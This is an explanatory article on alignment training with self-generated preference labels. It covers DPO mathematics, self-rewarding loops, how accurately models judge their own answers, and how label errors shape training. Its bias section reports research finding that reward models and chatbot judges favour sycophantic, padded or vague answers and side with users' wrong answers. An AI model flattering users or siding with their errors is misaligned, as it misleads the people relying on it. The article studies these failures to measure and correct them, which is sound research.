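# Self-generated preference data in model alignment: how a model's errors of judgement limit what it learns

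## How a model makes its own preference data

Developers usually finish a chatbot with preference training. By then the language model has learned to continue text and, from worked examples, to follow instructions. Developers then show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust it towards the marked answers. Paid annotators used to supply most of the marks. With self-generated preference data, the model in training, or an earlier copy of it, both writes the answers and marks the better one. These marks cost very little, but any wrong ones become part of the model's own training data.

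Take a request that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, use as an illustration. A user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi. One answer agrees and recommends an app. Another declines, calls the idea an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble. Now show a model the request and both answers, labelled (A) and (B), and ask: "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" If it picks (B), the refusal becomes the preferred answer and the app recommendation the rejected one. Training then makes the refusal more probable relative to the recommendation, on this prompt and, if all goes well, on prompts like it. Had the model picked (A), exactly the same procedure would have run with the roles reversed. (In the paper the refusal is the model's own revision of its first answer, and serves as an example to imitate. The comparisons come at a later stage, in the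 format just described.)

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The model that chooses between them is the judge, and in self-judging the same model also wrote the answers. To measure a judge, researchers need labels they are willing to treat as right. These gold labels may come from people, an answer key or a stronger model. The error rate, ε, is the share of self-generated labels that disagree with the gold labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compute its complement by turning each AI preference into a hard choice and taking the share that match the human choice. For summaries, they kept only the comparisons on which the annotators had been highly confident. That gives clean gold labels but leaves out the close calls, where a judge presumably errs more.

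A judge's error rate also depends on which answers it judges. A judge may do well on answers collected from other models and worse on the current model's answers, which are the ones that shape its training. Data and measurements are on-policy when they use answers from the current version of the model. A reward model is a separate network that learns from preference pairs to score answers. Lee and colleagues describe how it goes stale even within one training run, because it learned from the initial model's answers and the answers drift away from those as training proceeds.

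### What one training step does

The older route from preference pairs to a better model had two stages: fit a reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both. Their method, DPO, minimises

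$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"). $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pairs in the training data.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$.
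- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference. A small β lets the model move further.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The score $s(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more probable and negative if training has made $y$ less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin, and shrinks as the margin grows.

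The form of the loss follows from the older objective. If answers have a reward $r$ and the penalty has strength β, the optimal model assigns each answer its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons in which the chance that one answer beats another is σ of the difference in their rewards. The prompt-only term cancels in the subtraction, leaving the expression in the loss. The language model's own probabilities, measured against the reference, therefore serve as the reward model.

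On the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how far the current margin falls short of the label. This weight starts at 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the margin is only 0.14 and the weight is still 0.47. The weight falls to 0.1 only after the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes in each token's probability can produce a shift this large, because they multiply across an answer of several hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time).

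Because the DPO loss contains only a difference between the two answers, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. No term in the loss depends on who produced the label, and swapping the two answers reverses the direction of the first training step without changing its size. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback in general as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. With a model as the judge, DPO fits the reward that best explains that model's preferences.

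### Four sources of a label

Prompting a model to judge its own answers is the most direct way to produce preference data, and it works for any kind of answer. Methods differ in how they word the prompt and interpret the reply. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities that the judge gave to (A) and (B) as soft labels, so a verdict of 0.6 against 0.4 counted for less than a firmer one. When they let the judge reason in writing first, its verdicts came out close to 0 or 1, and they got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Lee and colleagues asked for "1" or "2" and put every pair to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, because judges, especially smaller ones, tend to favour answers in a particular position. These methods all assume that the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones and that it interprets the criterion as intended.

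A model can label its own answers without a judging prompt by checking which ones agree. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest version, TTRL, in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training signals that do not depend on people. The model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent final answer is treated as correct. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if not. An attempt that matches can then be paired with one that does not, giving a preference pair. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits arithmetic better than advice. More importantly, it assumes that correct attempts agree with each other and mistaken ones differ, so if the model consistently makes the same mistake, the method will reward that mistake.

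A model's confidence in its answers can also be used to rank them, in place of a verdict. This confidence is calculated from the model's token predictions for the answer itself, rather than from the probability of a verdict such as the "1" or "2" above. One method adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Another measures how concentrated the model's predictions were at each step, regardless of which token it picked. The two methods can rank the same answers differently, and a plain sum favours short answers because each added token can only lower it. A model may also assign high probability to a fluent answer that is wrong. According to Yang and colleagues, rewarding confidence is informative only if the model already puts useful probability on good solutions and its confidence is correlated with correctness on the kind of task at hand.

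The remaining method sets the preference labels before the answers exist, by asking the model for a good answer and then a deliberately worse one. Yang and colleagues describe one such system, Self-Taught Evaluators, which starts from human-written instructions without preference labels and constructs a preferred and an inferior response to each. The model then judges each pair, and the system keeps its reasoning only where the verdict matches the preset label. This data trains the judge, not the model that answers users. Because the labels don't depend on the model's verdicts, a wrong verdict can't produce a wrong label. The method does assume that the answer the model made worse on request is actually worse, and in the respect that the training should teach.

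### From AI feedback to the self-rewarding loop

The early work did not use self-judging in the strict sense. In *Constitutional AI*, the model being trained wrote the pairs of answers, but the judge was typically a separate language model that had only been pretrained. It compared each pair under one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and produced 182,831 harmlessness labels. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, and a reward model learned from the mixture. Lee and colleagues then compared AI labels with human ones directly, and found that human evaluators liked the resulting models about equally in summarisation and helpful dialogue. Their judge was usually much larger than the model being trained. In one experiment on helpful dialogue, though, both started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and the judge stayed frozen while the other model was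 trained.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change too. They began with Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and gave it ordinary supervised training on two sets of examples. The first set had 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. The second had 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. A model wrote the justifications and scores in the second set, and the researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers as human annotators had. Each round then runs as follows.

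1. A model writes new prompts, in imitation of eight examples, six of them from the human-written set. In the main experiments this was a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, and filters removed near-duplicates and unsuitable prompts.
2. The current model writes four candidate answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The same model scores each candidate out of five. The judging prompt awards points one by one: for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for usefulness, for a clear and well-organised answer in the manner of an AI assistant, and for expert quality. The model scores every candidate three times, and the average counts.
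4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates become a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with β at 0.1.
6. The updated model takes over both jobs, writing and judging, for the next round.

For example, if four answers had average scores of 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 2.67, the first and last would form the pair and the other two would be discarded. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the next 6,942. Both the answers and the judging improved over these rounds by the paper's own measures, though the researchers call their results preliminary.

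When Yuan and colleagues left out the examples of how to judge, the model often broke the scoring format, and when it followed the format it tended to give a score of 4. Almost all comparisons were therefore ties, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. DPO needs pairs in which one answer is preferred, so it cannot learn from a judge that scores every answer the same, even if each score is reasonable on its own. Much of what the model learned also came from the rejected answers, since adding 11,254 answers with a perfect score as plain examples to imitate brought no gain over the supervised baseline.

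The process also depended on people and on another company's model. People wrote the seed answers and the scoring criteria, and their rankings were used to filter the judging examples. Claude 2 compared the outputs of successive checkpoints to help determine when to stop training. Yang and colleagues note that many methods that do without preference labels still rely on initial supervised training, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed.

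More recent systems tend to use the model's own judgement more narrowly. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a final stage of on-policy training, in which the model writes text and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialist models, each trained for a domain such as mathematics or coding, assign to it. The model does not judge its own text in this stage. It does use its own judgement in the evaluation on formal mathematics, where in one set-up it filters draft solutions before an agent turns them into machine-checkable proofs. A strict external verifier then decides which proofs to accept.

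*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, includes self-judging in the training reward. A copy of the model compares each line of reasoning with the others sampled for the same question. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the average becomes a reward, so a line of reasoning with two wins and a tie gets 0.83. The method multiplies this reward by a fixed weight and adds it to a separate reward for the outcome. *AudioRSI* presents it as an advantage that the judge's standard stays close to what the model can do. But a gap in the model's understanding is likely to affect its judging too, and checking the outcome reveals the gap only when it changes the final answer.

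## How accurately models judge answers, and which mistakes recur

A judge's accuracy on pairs of answers is 1 − ε, the complement of its error rate. For a reward model $r$ and a gold reward $r_G$, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the average, over pairs of answers, of whether the two rewards point the same way:

$$\text{acc} = \mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big\{\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\big\}\Big]$$

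The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the signs match and 0 if they don't, so only the order of the scores counts. A judge that scores two answers 4.9 and 5.0 gets the same credit as one that scores them 1 and 5. A judge that gives both answers a 4 gets no credit if the gold labels rank one above the other.

The formula does not specify the source of the pairs, $\mathcal{D}$, and this choice can change the result a great deal. Most published figures use public benchmarks. As Yang and colleagues describe them, RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy on chat, reasoning and safety, while RewardBench 2 adds unseen human prompts and has the judge pick the best of four answers. RM-Bench rewrites the same content in different styles to catch judges that reward length or formatting. All three use fixed sets of answers, so a judge that scores well on them may not do as well on the current model's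 own answers.

A model's own answers to a question are probably closer in quality than the answers paired in a benchmark, because they draw on the same knowledge and habits. Suppose a judge correctly ranks 95% of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and 60% of close pairs (these figures are invented). It would score 88% on a benchmark where four in five pairs have a clearly better answer, but only 67% on the model's own pairs if four in five of those are close.

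*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the performance of the model trained on its scores, though reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of gold labels. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports accuracy separately on training prompts and on RewardBench 2, using gold labels from another reward model, ArmoRM. On RewardBench 2, a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters agreed with ArmoRM on 46.7% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be error, and some may reflect different preferences in the two models.

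Two judges can give a model the same overall rating while disagreeing about many individual pairs, so overall ratings don't show how accurately a judge compares answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trains models to write stories, measures agreement on pairs of human stories separately from agreement on the model's own changing stories.

### Measuring a judge on the model's own answers

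Self-reward fidelity, the on-policy version of accuracy, is the rate at which a model's verdicts on its own answers agree with gold labels. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes close to measuring it in agents that fix software. The model compares two of its own attempts at a task, both of which passed all the tests, and picks the one it judges to have better debugging and editing behaviour. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of these verdicts with those of Kimi K2.5, an outside model. Agreement was around 0.6 to 0.7 in macro F1, where guessing between two equally common verdicts would score about 0.5, and late in training it fell somewhat. The trained models still kept improving on their tasks. The pairs are about as closely matched as pairs get, and Kimi K2.5 may well be wrong on some of them.

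A judge's accuracy doesn't have to fall as the model changes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged all 25,600 answers that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote in each training run, and checked them against an answer key. The paper's proposed judge gave probabilities of correctness that were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same underlying model. The proposed judge's average reward never rose above the true share of correct answers. This is reassuring for questions with an answer key, but it is weak evidence about judging advice or prose.

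A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often individual verdicts change between runs. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, ran the same judge twice on the same inputs with some randomness in its sampling, and 6–9% of the verdicts flipped while overall accuracy barely changed. Averaging several runs should remove some of this noise, but not the mistakes that the judge makes every time. Using a panel of judges doesn't help much either. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases, and a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point.

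### The generation–verification gap

Accuracy can also flatter a judge. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time and has nothing to teach. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore measured how much better a model's answers become when a judge's verdicts select or reweight them. They call this the generation–verification gap:

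$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

- $f$ is the model that writes the answers and $g$ is the judge. In self-judging they are the same model.
- $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers, which for mathematics is the share that are correct.
- $\hat u_g$ is the judge's score for an answer, and $w$ turns the score into a weight. The simplest choice is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest.
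- $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the reweighted model. For each prompt, it multiplies the probability of every answer by its weight and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 correct and 16 wrong, so 77% of the accepted answers are correct. The gap between this share and the original 60% is 17 percentage points. If the judge also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, the share would stay at 60% and the gap would be zero. The gap is negative if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

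A model that is right 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible on that prompt. In the example, the improvement is 17 points out of a possible 40, or 43%.

How much a model improves after training is not a clean measure of how well it judges answers, because training changes other things too. In some runs, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap could explain, and the researchers traced the excess to models learning to write the final answer in the required format.

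Their experiments used base models, which have had no preference training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. The main tests were 1,320 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 5,000 harder problems from a benchmark called MATH. The smallest models gained nothing from their own verdicts under nearly all the judging methods, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B were in this group. (The rule isn't perfectly clean: in one of the paper's tables, Qwen-2 0.5B has a gap of 3.4 points with a multiple-choice verdict at the best threshold.)

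When the judge reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap for larger models grew with pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in initial training. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of compute, with a different slope for each model family. They saw no such trend in the absolute gap. When they varied the writer and the judge separately, the gap grew with the judge's strength and shrank with the writer's, since a strong writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

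Judging was not always easier than answering. On 3,610 trivia questions, every gap in the Qwen-2 family was below one percentage point. A computer program can check a finished sudoku grid far more easily than it can fill one in, yet on 4-by-4 puzzles only the largest models gained from their own verdicts. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps of about zero. The researchers suggest that pre-training data contains plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked sudoku.

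### What newer models add

These results date from December 2024, and the trend with compute may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example above, this is again 17 points. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from unrelated models. For Qwen3 and the DeepSeek reasoning models, the gain from self-judging was minimal.

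Lu and colleagues point out that Song's team studied older model families. Older families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 also show larger gains in Lu's data. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. But the explanation is plausible, because a model that has already caught the errors it can catch will find few more on a second look.

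Another pattern in the same data is more worrying for self-training. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate judges overall, but they accepted wrong answers more often when those answers were their own or came from related models. Their false-positive rate on answers from unrelated models was slightly lower.

Verifier gain pools all the questions in a dataset, so it somewhat overstates how well a model can judge preference pairs. A judge that merely accepts more answers to easy questions will show a gain, because those answers are more often correct. Judging preference pairs is harder, because the model must tell which of two answers to the same question is better.

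Training can improve judging. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did better on all six benchmarks. Some models may therefore judge their own answers poorly simply because they haven't been trained to judge. This training requires correct labels for the solutions, which self-generated data was supposed to make unnecessary.

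### Facts that a model can confirm but not recall

For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. Every model learned to confirm a fact before it could produce it unaided. When training moved on to unrelated material, the ability to produce the facts collapsed, while the ability to confirm them faded more slowly. These results complicate the seemingly simple explanation for the near-zero gap on trivia, that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't, and judging adds nothing.

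The same thing happens in much larger models. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort was right half the time. Asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. Suppose the model judges two different scores for the same game, one of which is true. If its verdicts are independent, it accepts only the true score 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, which would yield no preference pair.

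I don't think this can overturn the null result on trivia, because the two experiments test different wrong answers. Song's models judged answers they had written themselves, whereas Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the false candidates from outside. A model that has learned a false score will write it and then confirm it, so no gap will appear, however well the model rejects other people's errors. The new work also predicts no gap for facts that a model has barely seen or has learned thoroughly. Self-judging might help with facts between those extremes, but the researchers did not test whether picking the best of several answers works there.

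They also found two recurring errors that would distort labels. When they retrained a model so that a fact had a new answer, it gave only the new answer when asked the question, but it still accepted the old one as correct when asked to judge it. On questions about the pop charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a false ranking if the song had held that rank in a neighbouring week. More reasoning didn't reliably help. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements, and Gemini 3 less likely to accept either.

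### Two verdicts from one model

So far, a model's judgement has meant its reply to a judging prompt. For a model trained with DPO, the score in the DPO loss also ranks any two answers, without a judging prompt. If training works as intended, the two rankings should mostly match.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* by repeating the self-rewarding loop with Mistral-7B, an open model. They compared the two rankings on the pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on, and on new pairs.

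| Round | Disagreement on pairs already used in training | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00% | 49.53% |
| 2 | 48.61% | 50.33% |
| 3 | 48.29% | 52.47% |

Two judges choosing at random would also disagree on about half the pairs. The disagreement rate also sets a minimum for the judges' combined error rate, even without gold labels. If two judges disagree on a pair, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. At 50% disagreement, the two error rates must add up to at least 50%, so at least one judge is wrong on a quarter of the pairs or more.

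Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. The DPO score normally stays close to the labels it was trained on, so on old pairs the disagreement should mainly reflect a difference between the current prompted judge and the one from a round earlier. The judge may have improved, which would mean that the earlier labels were poor, or it may not have improved much, because nothing in the loop trains it to judge. The figures are discouraging under either explanation, because even if the later judge had been perfect, the earlier one would have been labelling at close to chance.

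This result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model with a judge that scores one answer at a time, and larger models may be more consistent. But Song and colleagues found something similar in a different set-up. In Qwen-1.5 7B, scores from a multiple-choice prompt correlated only weakly with scores from a prompt that asked for written reasoning, so a model's preference depends a good deal on how it is prompted.

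On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found that when the prompted judge and the DPO score agreed on a pair, they were more accurate than either was overall. Disagreement can therefore help identify less reliable judgements. The DPO score was more accurate overall than the prompted judge.

### Errors that favour the same kind of answer

Some wrong labels are independent errors, which vary from prompt to prompt without a common cause. Much of the flip-flopping described above may be of this kind. Shared errors favour the same kind of answer on many prompts, so a model trained on them can learn to give that kind of answer. Researchers find shared errors by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

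Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. They then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions had any side effects of rewriting. In the specific version of an answer about the benefits of exercise, for instance, exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while in the vague version it helps with weight and supports health. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the gold label. The model judges were four reward models and three commercial chatbots.

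Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, mostly on questions with known answers.

| Feature | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Judges choose the padded version in 60.1% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| List formatting | Judges choose the list in 89.5% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Jargon, vagueness | For each, reward models contradict the human majority in over 50% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
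| Sycophantic tone | Chatbot judges choose it in about 75–85% of pairs, people in about 50% | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | Reward models side with the user in 24–63% of cases | Fein and colleagues |
| Admitted uncertainty | Accuracy drops by 22.6% on average when the correct answer is hedged | Fein and colleagues |
| Order of the options | Deviations of 2–28% across positions | Fein and colleagues |
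| Model-specific style | Average correlation with reward of 0.08–0.12 in size, and 0.2–0.4 for some styles | Fein and colleagues |

Across the five features in the first study, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The researchers built the pairs to bring out the biases, so this is not a typical error rate. A strong preference also doesn't always mean a large error. Judges chose lists almost nine times in ten, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models' preferences conflicted with theirs in only about 13–15% of those pairs. Lists may still be a problem if a model starts using them everywhere.

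The four reward models seem to have picked up these preferences from mild regularities in their training data and exaggerated them. All four learned from the same preference dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from it. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, only a slight preference. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

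Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can leave it with a preference for short ones. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on grade-school problems, comparing a wrong answer with a short correct answer and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to stop them rewarding length, favoured brevity and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

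The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. Even on these, the model often preferred the wrong answer once the user had suggested it. The results on order concern where the correct option sits in a list, not the order in which a judge reads two whole answers. For the latter, Song and colleagues found only a slight bias toward the first answer, which their judges preferred with an average probability of 0.56.

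### Which biases a simple correction removes

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from inside the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activation $\mathbf h$, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged the activations for answers with a feature, such as hedging, and for matching answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf p$, scaled to length one, and the correction subtracts whatever part of an activation lies along it:

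$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}} = \mathbf h - (\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

The correction reduced the biases for length and uncertainty and evened out the effect of position in three of the five models. In the older reward model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The length correction hardly changed average accuracy on that benchmark, which went from 70.1% to 69.3%.

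Subtracting one direction from the model's activations failed to correct for sycophancy and model-specific style. Reward models that sided less often with a mistaken user also sided less often with a user who was right. Agreement with the user seems to be mixed up with signals that the judge needs, so the subtraction removes both. For style, the researchers argue that the signal is entangled with content and arises differently on different prompts.

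Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with added examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' overall rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had not been overrating those features relative to people and the new examples made them penalize the features too heavily.

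Most of these numbers come from reward models, but a model that judges its own answers usually does so by responding to a prompt, so the numbers may not carry over. The three chatbots are a closer comparison, and they also clearly overrated long, vague and sycophantic answers.

### Do judges favour their own text?

Another suspected bias is self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models rated their own news summaries above those of others, and that this preference went along with an ability to recognise their own writing. Because a good model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, later experiments looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse according to gold labels. Judges still often chose it.

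Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed a remaining gap in the argument. If a judge answered a question wrongly, the question was probably hard for it, and it may be hard to judge as well. A judge that guesses on hard questions will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time without any fondness for its own writing. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival answer, and measured the difference:

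$$T = \mathbb{E}\big[s_J(x,o_J,o_R) - s_J(x,o_K,o_R)\big]$$

Here $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for the first of the two answers shown. $o_J$ is the judge's own losing answer, $o_K$ is the other model's losing answer, and $o_R$ is the better answer that both lost to. Only a positive difference counts as self-preference.

They reran four earlier sets of experiments this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judge's general inaccuracy accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers 28.3% of the time and for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. In the reruns of the original summary experiments, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was considerably more likely to vote for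 another model's losing summary than for its own.

The other 10.4% remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of eleven models still significantly preferred their own answers. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Larger models tended to show more self-preference, and some self-preference also remained in tests of translation, truthfulness and following instructions. Asking the judge to reason first had mixed effects.

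The evidence is weaker for open-ended tasks, where other language models supplied the gold labels. Strong models make few mistakes to study, so the MMLU result for Qwen2.5 72B rests on 50 wrong answers. The comparison also depends on the two losing answers being about equally bad, although the researchers got similar results when they required both models to have made the same mistake.

The 89.6% is the more troubling figure for self-generated preference data. Those votes no longer count as favouritism, but they still went to the worse answer, and a wrong label does the same damage whatever caused it. Favouritism towards an author can't arise in the usual self-judging loop, because the same model wrote both answers. The model could still prefer whichever answer is more typical of its own style, but the test by Roytburg and colleagues would not detect this because it compares authors.

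## How wrong preference labels change what is learned

A single wrong label has the same effect on training whatever caused it. Over thousands of pairs, the cause matters because all the pairs adjust the same weights. Independent errors mostly cancel, so they slow training without changing its direction, but errors with a common cause add up and can change that direction.

### Independent errors at the start of training

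Let $g$ be the change that a correctly labelled pair makes to the model's weights on the first step of DPO. A wrong label reverses this change, so it contributes $-g$. If the judge is wrong with probability ε, the average contribution is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(-g) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,g$$

Suppose 100 pairs would all change the weights in the same way if labelled correctly. At an error rate of 10%, 90 pairs push the weights in the right direction and 10 push them in the opposite direction, so the net effect is that of 80 correct labels. At 30%, the split is 70 to 30, and the net effect is that of 40. At 50%, the two groups cancel and the model learns nothing on average. Beyond 50%, it would learn to prefer the responses that the gold labels mark as worse.

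This is a derivation from the DPO loss, not an experimental finding. For it to hold, every label must be equally likely to be wrong. The model must also still be identical to its reference, because only then does every pair have the same weight of 0.5.

The factor 1 − 2ε describes an average. Individual batches vary around it, and this variation matters more as the average shrinks. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed a simplified class of models and found that learning from randomly flipped labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as learning from clean ones, or about 1.6 times as many at 10% errors, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Their result applies to a corrected version of DPO and assumes that the developer knows the error rate.

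### Where training stops

Suppose that training has already given the better answer a margin of $m$ over the worse one. A correct label now has a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. A wrong label has a weight of $\sigma(m)$, which grows, because the model's ranking contradicts it more and more strongly. Averaging these weights over correct and wrong labels gives the net push towards the better answer:

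$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

| Margin $m$ | No errors | 10% errors | 30% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The first row is the result for the first step again, since 0.40 is 80% of 0.50. A negative number means that the labels, taken together, reduce the margin. The push is zero when $\sigma(-m)$ equals ε, so training settles at

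$$m^{*} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The margin settles at about 2.2 when 10% of labels are wrong, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%. At a margin of 2.2, each correct label has a weight of 0.1 and each wrong label a weight of 0.9, so nine correct labels balance one wrong one. If β is 0.1, a margin of 0.85 means that the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of about 4,800, compared with 3.5 billion at a margin of 2.2. If errors are independent and affect fewer than half the labels, the model therefore still learns the right ranking, but with a weaker preference. Without errors, the margin has no stopping point, because a larger margin always lowers the loss.

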